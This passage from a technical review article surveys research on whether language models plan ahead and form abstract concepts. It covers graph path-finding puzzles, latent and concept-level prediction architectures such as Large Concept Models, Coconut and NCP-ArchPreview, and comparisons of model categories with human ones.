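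Some large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, already train on several future tokens. This can make models worse at predicting the very next token, as it did with the multi-token methods that *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested for comparison. The paper's own method, which trains a model to predict its next internal state, solved nearly all the path-star puzzles. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model feed its internal states back into itself for several steps before it chose a token, and trained those steps to match the tokens that follow. Models trained this way did better on mazes, Sudoku and a logic task than models trained the ordinary way.

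### Whether ordinary training can succeed after all

Later work shows that the failure depends on details of the puzzle. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found that small transformers still failed the original task after 100 million examples, but several modest changes made it learnable with teacher forcing. One was to put any node on the right arm in the question, instead of always the last. If that node is 5, the model has to trace back only one edge to find 20, and it can extend this method to 31. Mixing arms of different lengths also worked, as did hiding some of the correct earlier nodes.

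In several of these versions, the model could still copy most of the path. Frydenlund therefore argues that the shortcut is only part of the problem, and that the original puzzle is hard to learn because it has no easier versions to practise on. However, none of the changes worked well on larger graphs.

He also doubts that choosing an arm is the hard part. In one experiment, the models first had to list the two ends of every arm in numerical order. They learned which node should begin the list but usually failed to find the other end of its arm, even though this required no choice. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. If he is right, the main difficulty is following a chain of edges internally. Planning an answer in the puzzle still requires that ability, so the models' failure to learn it matters whether or not it counts as a failure to plan.

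In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) solved the original puzzle with ordinary next-token prediction by also training the model to predict the text that describes the graph. Models trained this way on up to 50 million different examples got more than 95% of the paths right in most settings, while models trained on the same number of examples but only on the answers failed. It is unclear why predicting a random list of edges helps so much, but ordinary language models also learn from all of their training text, not just from answers.

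Accuracy jumped when the models learned to follow single edges, then stayed level for a long time before jumping again when they learned to choose the right arm. Larger graphs required far more examples. Diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in any order, needed many fewer because they started at the goal and worked backwards. Trainin and colleagues point out that this let the diffusion models avoid looking ahead.

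Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that training on stories causes a similar problem. A novelist may invent a secret in a character's past before writing the conflict it will explain. A model in training is given both the conflict and the secret before it has to predict the resolution, so it may learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to prepare for them. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and Frydenlund expects the problem to be weaker in complex tasks. Ordinary text contains many short, easy cases of looking ahead, which a model could learn from before harder ones.

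### How many steps a model can discover

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead models can learn to look when every training puzzle has arms of the same length and the model has to give only the first step. A small transformer learned to handle arms with three nodes after the centre, as in the example above, but not arms with four. The shortest arms that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported had four nodes after the centre, so the two results are compatible.

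Much larger models did only slightly better. After further training on the puzzles, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven when the researchers gave it examples in the prompt and turned off its written reasoning. The standard was lenient, because a model counted as reaching a given number of steps if it did reliably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

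Models trained on five-step puzzles could also solve some puzzles with six, seven or eight steps, but models trained directly on the longer puzzles never did better than chance. So the networks could carry out the longer search but could not learn it from long puzzles alone. When the five-step models failed on longer arms, they usually named a node further along the correct arm, as if they had stopped tracing too early.

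Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. Together, these results indicate that the main obstacle is the training rather than the transformer design. A fixed number of layers must still limit how many dependent steps a model can perform in one forward pass, but the models in the original experiment failed well before that limit.

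### When the graph is in the model's memory

A model can find paths much more easily in a graph it has memorised. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models on the edges of one very large path-star graph and on complete paths to some of its end nodes. They then asked for paths to other end nodes, without putting the graph in the prompt. The models succeeded on very large graphs, although models given even a small graph in the prompt had failed.

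The models had learned a vector for each node, and the similarity between two vectors reflected the distance between their nodes in the graph, even when the two nodes had never appeared together in training. A model could then choose an arm by finding the neighbour of the centre that was closest to the goal, without tracing each edge. On large graphs, this worked only if the training included every edge in both directions.

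The vectors contain a map of the whole graph, though no training example contained it. This is a simple kind of abstraction. Storing each edge separately would have fitted the edge data just as well, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues can only partly explain why the models learned the map. If models store facts about the world in the same way, they may plan more easily with facts learned in training than with facts from a prompt. So far, the evidence comes only from artificial graphs.

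### Choosing the punchline first

Many kinds of writing, such as jokes, have more than one good answer. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, use the example "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The word "sneakers" comes last, but the writer has to think of it early because it connects shoes with spies.

In their simplified version, a model learns a graph of parents and children, then has to write two children followed by the parent they share. The easiest method is to choose the parent first. But under teacher forcing, the model sees both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share and never learn to choose one in advance. It then has to learn which children are siblings pair by pair. If 10 parents have 50 children each, there are about 10 × 50² = 25,000 ordered pairs of siblings, but only 10 × 50 = 500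 links between parents and children.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding teacherless training to ordinary training raised this share almost fivefold on some tasks for a model with 2 billion parameters, but small transformers gained little or nothing. Models still learned something from ordinary training alone, so on these tasks it is inefficient rather than a complete failure. On summaries of news articles, the method increased variety only slightly.

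The researchers also added a string of random characters to the start of each training example. Given new random strings, the trained models produced varied answers even when the program always chose the most likely token. The researchers suspect, but have not shown, that the string lets the model commit to one idea before it writes. Each new string gives the model a different starting state, so it could settle on "owl" in advance on some runs and "cat" on others, which it can't do from an unchanging prompt.

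### Whether reinforcement learning adds pressure to plan

After next-token training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. The model no longer gets the correct earlier tokens as input, and a bad first step can lose it the whole reward. This creates an incentive to plan, but it doesn't necessarily make planning easier to learn.

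In the two-arm puzzle, a model that guesses would get the reward half the time. But the reward would only indicate whether the model had picked the right arm, which ordinary training already does by including the correct first node. The model would still have to discover the whole backward search at once. On harder problems, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, a model that cannot plan may almost never produce a correct answer to reward.

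Exploration could still help with cases missing from the training data. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses next-token training on example paths, assuming that the model's prediction depends only on the goal and the current node. The loss is then lowest when

P(next node) = (times it followed this node on the way to this goal) / (times this node appeared on the way to this goal)

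The model learns to copy these frequencies. The loss gives no guidance on combinations of node and goal that never appear in the examples, but a model that tries its own paths can get feedback on them.

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to write out its search, which makes the puzzle much easier. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write out the path back from the goal before answering, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. The researchers avoided reinforcement learning in their main experiments because it usually lets models reason in text, which would have hidden how far ahead the models could look internally.

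*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that transformers can learn to search in this way when they explore a tree and can go back up a branch. Because they can backtrack, they don't need to know the right path before their first move, so the proof does not answer the question about internal planning.

Nagarajan and colleagues leave open how well reinforcement learning would do on tasks like the one based on the sneakers joke. They point out that it aims to improve individual answers, and that it is unclear how to use it to make a model's answers more varied and original.

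## Models built to predict or reason with concepts instead of tokens

Training on several future tokens helped models with the graph puzzle, but the targets were still tokens. Some researchers have instead built models that predict or reason with larger internal representations. If writing one token at a time keeps ordinary models from forming abstract ideas, these models should do better, at least when both kinds get the same data, parameters and computation.

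### Predicting a whole sentence at once

In *Large Concept Models* (December 2024), Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta introduced a model that treats each sentence as one concept. They compare writing to giving a fifteen-minute talk. A speaker usually plans a sequence of ideas, then words them differently each time or even gives the talk in another language. The researchers expected a model with a separate level for such ideas to write more coherent long texts.

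Their Large Concept Model works in three steps:

- An encoder turns each sentence of the input into a vector.
- A transformer reads these vectors in order and predicts the vector of the next sentence.
- A decoder turns the predicted vector into words.

The encoder and decoder come from SONAR, an existing system that covers 200 languages. Its developers trained it to reproduce and translate sentences using only a single vector to carry each sentence from encoder to decoder. Barrault and colleagues left SONAR unchanged and trained only the transformer in the middle, which never handles words. The transformer therefore determines a sentence's content before the decoder writes the first word. LeCun thinks ordinary language models don't work in this order.

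They first trained the transformer to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the true vector:

loss = ‖predicted vector − true vector‖²

This worked badly because a text can usually continue in several ways. Suppose a story is equally likely to continue with "The dog fell asleep" or "A stranger knocked". The prediction with the lowest expected loss is halfway between the two sentences' vectors, and that point may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

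Diffusion, a method that many image generators use, worked much better. In training, the researchers add random noise to the true vector, and the model learns to remove it using the preceding sentences. To write a new sentence, the model starts from noise and removes it in 40 steps. Different noise can lead to different sentences, so the model can produce one continuation instead of an average of them all.

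The fairest test compared versions with 1.6 billion parameters to an ordinary token model with 1.4 billion, trained on the same data. All then had further training on stories. The table shows how closely their stories matched the wording of reference stories, and their coherence scores from an automatic grader, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Match with reference | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence vectors, squared distance | 23.7 | 0.482 |
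| Sentence vectors, diffusion (one network) | 33.4 | 0.968 |
| Sentence vectors, diffusion (two networks) | 33.6 | 0.938 |
| Tokens | 34.9 | 0.984 |

The token model did slightly better on both measures, so predicting whole sentences brought no advantage here, even in coherence.

A version of the Large Concept Model with 7 billion parameters had mixed results against token models of similar size. Its summaries of news articles matched human summaries slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B's did, by 36.5 to 35.0 on one collection and 23.7 to 20.4 on another. On the first collection, automatic graders rated its summaries much lower than Llama's for fluency (0.77 against 0.97) and for covering the main ideas (0.46 against 0.69). These graders may favour the style of token models, since they gave the human summaries only 0.85 and 0.59. But Llama was also far ahead at summarising long documents, where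 a separate level for ideas should have helped most. On the shortest of those summaries, Llama scored 37.7 and the Large Concept Model scored 26.9.

### Whether a sentence vector is a concept

The Large Concept Model got its best results in languages other than English. Barrault and colleagues trained it only on English, then had it summarise articles in 42 languages. On the six that Llama-3.1-8B also officially supports, its average score was 20.2, compared with 19.7 for Llama. It also did well in languages for which little training text exists, such as Burmese and Hausa.

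A Large Concept Model uses a kind of abstraction, but that abstraction comes from SONAR, which gives sentences with very similar meanings similar vectors. A model that learns to summarise vectors from English text can apply the same skill to vectors from Burmese. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* extends this to images and video by mapping the output of a visual encoder into SONAR's space. A Large Concept Model trained only on English text could then handle visual concepts.

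In other ways, the vectors look more like compressed sentences. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) explains that SONAR makes each vector by averaging its encoder's outputs for the tokens. After some extra training, the decoder could recover most of a sentence's original wording, scoring 86 to 88 out of 100 on a measure of overlapping phrases. A speaker's idea for part of a talk would not normally determine the wording so closely.

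A little noise in the vectors can also change the meaning of the decoded sentence, and this fragility was worst for text such as links, references and numbers. Another problem is that most sentences in the training data occur only once, so a model may never train on the same sentence vector twice, whereas it trains on a token such as "dog" in thousands of contexts.

Barrault and colleagues also trained a model to plan above the level of the sentence, by predicting a vector for the topic of the next passage before writing it. The model scored 2.82 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.74 for a model of the same size without these plans. This is direct evidence that explicit planning can help, but the gain is small. The plans used in training also came from a token model, Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the topic descriptions.

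The clearer advantage is efficiency on long texts. If sentences average 20 tokens, a 10,000-token text becomes 500 vectors. Attention compares pairs of positions, so the number of comparisons falls by a factor of 400 (20²). The 40 diffusion steps offset some of this saving, and a token model needs less compute when sentences are shorter than about ten tokens.

*SONAR-LLM* (2025) describes a successor that also predicts the next sentence's vector. Its training passes that vector through SONAR's decoder and measures the error on each token of the true sentence, which removes the need for diffusion. The model is therefore trained to get the words right, even though it predicts a sentence at a time. Its text was competitive in quality at sizes from 39 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

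### Reasoning without writing

An ordinary transformer has to write a token to get a result back to its bottom layer. Another Meta project from December 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), removed this restriction with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

While a Coconut model is reasoning, its next input is its own final state from the step before, instead of the vector for a written token:

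input(t + 1) = h(t)

The program feeds the model's state back into it a fixed number of times, and the model then answers in words. Hao and colleagues call each of these states a continuous thought.

They trained the model gradually, starting with questions that came with written reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. The loss covered only the text that remained:

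loss = −log P(remaining steps and answer | question, continuous thoughts)

Hao and colleagues point out that this training only requires a state to help predict what comes next, not to preserve the missing text. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the same training as compressing the earlier steps into a state that predicts the later ones. Either description could fit, because a compressed copy of a step would often help predict the next one.

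The main test was ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles made of statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus". The model has to find a chain of up to six statements that links a named individual to the right category. As in the path-star puzzle, many chains lead to a wrong answer.

### Can one state hold several options?

Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once. A model that writes out its reasoning has to choose one step and may get stuck, while a Coconut model could keep several open and drop the bad ones later. This would resemble breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a tree one level at a time.

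To look for this, they interrupted the continuous reasoning and had the model continue in words. One puzzle had four possible first steps. After one continuous thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through a different first step, "grimpus". So the first thought had not fixed the model's choice. Across the test puzzles, its probabilities were usually spread over several options after the first thought and more concentrated after the second.

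But any model that is unsure of the next word spreads its probabilities over several candidates, so this spread doesn't show that the state holds a separate record of each path or that the model follows several paths in parallel. Two later theoretical papers by Zhu and colleagues, which Hao and colleagues cite in an updated version of their paper, support the idea of parallel paths. One shows that a model using continuous thoughts can solve some tasks more efficiently by combining several paths in one state, and the other analyses how training could produce such states. These results make the explanation plausible, but they can't establish that the model in the ProsQA experiment works that way.

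The controls in Hao and colleagues' own experiments cast more doubt on it. All the models in the table started from GPT-2. The second column gives their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A pause token is a meaningless token that gives the model extra computation.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
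| Gradual training with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Gradual training with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts without gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, replacing the continuous thoughts with pause tokens, or with nothing, made almost no difference, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the gradual training. This training probably helps because removing the early steps forces the model to predict later ones without the correct start. Hiding the earlier nodes helped models learn the path-star puzzle in much the same way.

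The continuous thoughts mattered more for the maths problems, where they beat pause tokens by ten percentage points. The extra sequential computation could explain this, since a continuous thought goes through every layer again, while a pause token carries no result back to the first layer. Accuracy also rose when Hao and colleagues used two continuous thoughts per written step instead of one.

Written reasoning was still better at maths, though it took about 25 tokens compared with 8 for Coconut. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* suggests that choosing a token at each step allows precise calculation but risks an early mistake. This trade-off may be relevant here because arithmetic needs precision, while the main danger in ProsQA is an early mistake.

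When Hao and colleagues converted a continuous thought from a maths problem into tokens, they found likely intermediate results of the calculation. This resembles the 21 and 42 found in Claude with the J-lens, but Hao and colleagues only read the state and did not swap one value for another. Coconut shows that a model can reason to some extent without writing, but it does not show that the model's states are more abstract than those of an ordinary model.

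Other designs tie the internal states more closely to written reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one called CODI, which trains a model to give the right answer and, at certain steps, to match its states to those of a model that reasons in words. If this works as intended, the states inherit the structure of the written steps, so it would be odd to treat them as thought unrelated to language.

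### Adding concepts to next-token prediction

Newer designs tend to add a concept-level target to ordinary training instead of replacing tokens. The largest is NCP-ArchPreview, an 8.9-billion-parameter model trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. The Intern-NCP Team, from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released it in September 2026 (*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, 2026).

The design borrows from joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA learns to predict a representation of a missing part of its input, such as a hidden region of an image, instead of every pixel in it. The model can then ignore details that are hard to predict and not worth representing. Researchers have built JEPAs for images and video, but the team says that predicting representations is still little explored for language. A related method, which worked on the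 path-star puzzle, trains a model to predict its own next state.

In NCP-ArchPreview, a concept is the average of the model's states at four consecutive tokens:

c = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) / 4

The model processes text in this order:

- Sixteen ordinary layers produce a state for each token, and the model averages these states in groups of four.
- Eight further layers, the Concept Module, read the averages so far and predict the next one.
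- The model adds the predicted concept to the token states, and another 16 layers use the result to write the next tokens one at a time.

To keep its predictions close to realistic states, the model builds them from a learned set of vectors. It divides each concept into 32 segments and has a codebook of 128 possible vectors for each segment. The Concept Module assigns probabilities to the entries in each codebook and takes the weighted average:

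predicted segment = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₁₂₈e₁₂₈

The training loss is the sum of the error on the next token, the squared distance between the predicted and actual concept, and a term that keeps the codebooks close to the states they represent.

The squared distance encourages the model to predict an average of the different possible continuations, as in the first version of the Large Concept Model. This probably does less harm here, because the predicted concept only guides the later layers, which still choose each token.

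These concepts are much less like ideas than the name suggests, because each covers a fixed group of four tokens. In a sentence that begins "The capital of Texas is Austin, and", one group might cover "The capital of Texas" and the next "is Austin, and". An extra word at the start would shift every boundary. The codebooks also allow 128³², or about 10⁶⁷, combinations, while the training text contains only about 1.4 trillion groups of four tokens. The design therefore does not force two wordings of the same idea to share a code. A group's states may still contain abstract information, as they do in an ordinary transformer, but the team did not test whether the codes keep their meaning across different wordings.

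The *Technical Report* mentions two related models, DLCM and H-Net, which instead divide text into groups whose length depends on the input. This could avoid arbitrary boundaries, but a group of words with sensible boundaries is not necessarily a concept.

### Where the gains come from

The team compared NCP-ArchPreview with OLMo-3-7B, the open token model they based it on. Trained on the same data, NCP-ArchPreview reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens. By the end of the main training stage, its loss was 0.091 lower, so it typically gave the correct next token about 10% more probability. It averaged 49.0 across the team's benchmarks, compared with 46.6 for OLMo, and solved 45.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 39.3%.

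The advantage shrank after a second stage of training on 100 billion more tokens, with averages of 57.6 and 57.0. NCP-ArchPreview still scored higher on GSM8K (83.0% to 79.7%) but lower on the programming test HumanEval (45.6% to 49.3%).

NCP-ArchPreview also has more parameters than OLMo. Its Concept Module adds eight layers, but they run once for every four tokens, so they cost about as much as two ordinary layers:

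32 + 8/4 = 34 layers' worth of computation

32 + 8 = 40 layers' worth of parameters

The team therefore trained ordinary versions with 34 and 40 layers and compared all the models over the first 200 billion tokens. NCP-ArchPreview clearly beat the 34-layer version, so extra computation can't explain its gains. It came close to the 40-layer version, which has the same number of parameters, while using 85% of the computation, so the gain is in efficiency.

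Part of the improvement comes from extra connections that let layers reuse the results of many earlier layers, which has nothing to do with concepts. In a version with about 1 billion parameters, these connections lowered the loss by 0.032 and required almost no extra computation. At 3 billion parameters, the ordinary model had the same kind of connections, and the concept version's average loss was only 0.0098 lower. The two tests measured loss over different parts of training, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the connections matter a lot.

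In the 3-billion-parameter test, the concept version used slightly less computation than the ordinary model but had more layers, so even this small gain could be partly due to extra parameters. When the team added the parts of the design one at a time, adding the concept-prediction loss after the Concept Module and the connections improved the results further. This is better evidence that the training target itself helps.

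The target may help for some reason other than making the model more abstract. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method in smaller models, attributes its benefit to a harder training task. A model that has to predict the average state of the next four tokens can't rely only on what helps it predict the next word. Multi-token prediction could help for the same reason, and in the 3-billion-parameter test, adding it to the concept version lowered the loss further.

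Two other experiments show that the predicted concepts are useful. In one, the team trained only the codebooks and the parts that choose among their entries, about 17 million parameters, on trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 49.5%, so changes to this part of the model can affect its answers. In the other, a small model drafted several tokens at a time for NCP-ArchPreview to check. When the small model had access to the Concept Module's states, the text advanced by an average of 6.18 tokens per check instead of 5.93. The states therefore contain some information about upcoming words that the small model was not getting from the token states.

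### Rewarding a meaning instead of a word

In *Conceptizer* (October 2026), Zheng and Shani use "concept" in a sense closer to its ordinary meaning. They point out that next-token training penalises every alternative to the word in the text, even one that means the same. They made a list of about 9,000 concepts from words that can replace one another in context. Their training also rewards a model for predicting the right concept.

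Suppose a review says "The film was great", and before the last word a model gives "great" a probability of 0.3 and "excellent" 0.4. The ordinary loss counts only "great":

−log 0.3 = 1.20

If the two words belong to one concept, a simple concept-level loss would add their probabilities:

−log(0.3 + 0.4) = 0.36

Training then pushes the model less toward learning which of the two words a writer used and more toward learning that the review is positive.

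Zheng and Shani applied this to models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and compared it with three other training methods. Conceptizer predicted the actual next token best at positions where the target word belonged to a concept. It also improved results on knowledge and sentiment tasks, while common-sense results stayed about the same. It adds no parameters, so extra capacity can't explain the gains.

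The models also gave more probability to synonyms, but that is weak evidence of abstraction because the training rewards it directly. Their improvement at predicting the actual next word is stronger evidence, since spreading probability over synonyms would by itself make that prediction worse. Still, each concept corresponds to a choice of word at one position. The method could help a model represent what "great" and "excellent" have in common, but it does not train the model to plan a sentence or an argument.

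### Compared with the leading models

The strongest public models in late 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are far more capable than any of the models described here. NCP-ArchPreview solves fewer than half of HumanEval's short programming problems, while leading systems can write working programs thousands of tokens long. Those systems are also much larger and have had far more training, so the gap is weak evidence about whether predicting concepts helps. Their developers don't publish full details, and some may already use similar targets in training.

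It is also unclear how much the new designs would help at that scale. The Intern-NCP Team estimates that OLMo needs 1.74 times as much computation as NCP-ArchPreview to reach the same loss. But that estimate comes from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computation used to train the full 8.9-billion-parameter model, which is itself small by current standards. The team expects the model's shorter sequence of concepts to be especially useful for long documents, but it has not trained the full-size model on them.

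## How abstract the models' concepts are compared with people's

The information a model holds before it writes the words may not be very abstract. The rhyme sound that Gemma-3-27B keeps at the line break is closely tied to wording, and the four-token averages in NCP-ArchPreview do not necessarily represent single ideas. People who know what a bird is can tell birds from furniture, and will usually say that a robin is a better example than a penguin. They can also extend a pattern to a word they have never seen, or follow a rule like "the first item comes back at the end" whatever the items are. Researchers have tested models on all of these abilities.

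### Sorting birds from furniture

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared models' categories with people's. They used three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories. For example, people rated an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash.

The team took vectors for the same items from more than 40 open models. Some came from the input table, before any layer had processed them. Others came from the hidden layers as the model processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." A program then sorted the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, without using any other information about the categories.

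The groups matched people's categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that processes text but isn't designed to generate it, scored 0.60, matching models a hundred times its size. The figures for the input vectors are less certain, because the main text gives an average of about 0.45, but a table in the appendix lists BERT-large at 0.27 or less and Llama-3.1-70B below 0.05.

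The match on typicality was much weaker. The researchers measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and checked whether the closest items were the ones people found most typical. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were the same. Most models scored below 0.2, and Llama 3 70B scored about 0.15 with its input vectors. Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, scored between 0.35 and 0.44.

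So text does contain information about typicality, and a large model may well have learned it without storing it as closeness between two vectors. The measure of closeness also counts every number in a vector, including any related to spelling or grammar. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know a robin is a typical bird.

The first version of the study, from May 2025, looked only at input vectors, so it could not show how models represent a word once they start processing it. The latest version adds the hidden layers and many more models, and its main conclusions are the same. It also reports that the layers that separate categories best tend to match typicality worse than the input vectors do, although a few models, such as Phi-2, mostly show the opposite pattern.

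### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade between compression and meaning. Calling something a "bird" saves a lot of detail, but it also hides the difference between a robin and a penguin. They score any way of grouping items with

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that you gain about an item's identity by knowing its group. With eight items in two groups of four, complexity is 1 bit, because knowing the group halves the possibilities. With each of the eight items in its own group, it is 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The researchers weight distortion by β, which they set to 1.

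The groups made from models' vectors scored as more efficient than the human categories, whatever the number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because they are more useful for flexible reasoning.

But the result is partly built into the method. The psychology studies supplied categories and ratings, not vectors, so the distances have to come from a model. The grouping program is designed to make those distances small, which people were never trying to do, so their categories were unlikely to do better. The measure used for the comparison also had no clear relationship with how well 13 models did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so it may not capture anything that matters much for reasoning.

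### Working out a concept from its definition

A single word is a poor way to pick out a concept, since "bat", for example, can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models descriptions instead. A prompt contained some examples, each with a description, an arrow and the matching word, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and another arrow. The model had to supply "moon".

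Llama 3 70B gave the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. The researchers read the model's state for 1,854 everyday objects at the final arrow, just before it wrote the word, and compared the similarities between these states under different sets of examples. The pattern of similarities with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern with 120, so the model relates the concepts to one another in much the same way whatever examples it has just seen.

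These relations also resemble people's:

| Test | Llama 3 70B | Word vectors (FastText) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings of how similar two words are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Picking the same odd one out of three objects as people | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Placing objects in the right one of 23 categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Guessing would score 33% on the odd-one-out test, and no method could score much above 68%, because people disagree with one another. The people in that test were looking at pictures, and the model did worst when they had chosen by colour or texture, as one would expect of a system that has learned only from text.

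In another test, Xu and colleagues ranked items on features such as the speed or size of animals. They gave the model the two extremes, subtracted the state for the smallest animal from the state for the largest, and measured where each of the other animals fell on the line between them. The correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature, with a median of 0.82. Typicality might also be recoverable from one direction in the vectors instead of the whole vectors, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

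The researchers also compared the model's states with brain scans of three people looking at pictures of 720 of the objects. A linear map from the states predicted activity across much of the visual system. In early visual areas, which process features such as edges and colour, representations built from people's own similarity judgements explained more of the activity than the model's states did. The model's states contributed most in areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places.

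This is good evidence that training on text alone can produce concepts organised much like people's, but weaker evidence about how the model uses them. The researchers didn't change the states to see what would happen, and they point out that a model may not rely on these representations when it writes ordinary text. They also read the state in the second-to-last layer, where the model is about to write the word, so some of what they found may reflect the word "moon" rather than the concept. However, the model's states did much better than ordinary word vectors.

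### Adding "-ness" or "-ity" to invented words

People can apply a concept to something new in at least two ways. They can follow a rule, or they can think of similar cases and do what worked there. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) investigates which of these a model does when it turns adjectives into nouns.

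English turns adjectives into nouns by adding "-ness" or "-ity". Adjectives in "-ish" nearly always take "-ness" (selfishness), and those in "-able" usually take "-ity" (availability), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers invented 200 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that none occurred in the training data of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They then recorded whether GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the "-ness" noun or the "-ity" noun.

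For comparison, they fitted two much simpler programs to the same training data. One works out rules from the words, and the other stores the words and copies the ones most similar to a new word. The two programs made the same choices on "-able" and "-ish", so these endings couldn't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

On the irregular endings, the program that works from similar words matched GPT-J's choices more often than the best rule program did, by 69% to 66% for "-ive" and 70% to 66% for "-ous". The difference for "-ive" was too small to be statistically reliable. Since guessing would match half the time, neither program explains GPT-J's choices very well.

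The rule program and GPT-J chose different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". The program had learned that adjectives ending in "-tive" take "-ity", so it chose "pepulativity". GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", matching the real word "manipulativeness", which appears 1,544 times in the training data, compared with 26 times for "manipulativity".

Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J's predictions were more confident for nouns that appeared often in its training data, even with regular endings like "-ish". They argue that a rule would apply equally to common and rare words, and conclude that the model uses no rule for any of these endings. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model could use a rule and also memorize common words, and for new words in "-ish" GPT-J almost always chose "-ness".

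It would also be wrong to take this as a contrast between models that copy examples and people who follow rules. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers about the same invented words. The table shows how often each system agreed with the majority:

| Ending | Rule program | Similar-word program | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| -ish | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
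| -ive | 72% | 76% | 63% | 44% |
| -ous | 56% | 64% | 50% | 40% |

The program that works from similar words also matched people best, as long as it counted each different word once. GPT-J seems to count every occurrence, so one very common word can outweigh many rare ones. People appear to ignore how often they have met each word and go by how many different words follow the pattern, which is a small step of abstraction that GPT-J doesn't take.

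GPT-4's choices were even further from people's than GPT-J's were on the irregular endings. But both models are old by late-2026 standards, and the test is narrow, since it covers only a choice between two endings that even educated speakers disagree about.

### A role that any word can fill

Some ideas don't depend on particular words. In both "cup tree cup" and "dog pen dog", the first word is repeated at the end. Psychologists call this pattern ABA and the one in "tree cup cup" ABB, where A and B are roles that any word can fill. They have used such patterns to argue that even babies learn abstract rules.

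In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two examples of one pattern and the first two words of a third. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on which words usually appear together. It completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time.

The researchers found three kinds of attention head that do most of the work:

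- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work out the role of a word. The second "cup" in "cup tree cup" attends to the first, and the head passes on the position of the match more than the word itself.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, compare the roles in the two examples and predict which role comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and raise its score.

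Yang and colleagues tested the roles by patching activations between two prompts. For example, one prompt might contain the ABA example "cup tree cup" and end with "sky pen", while the other contains the ABB example "tree cup cup" and ends with "pen sky". The correct answer to both is "sky". The last word of both examples is "cup", but it has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. Copying only the role from the second prompt into the first should make the model follow ABB and answer "pen".

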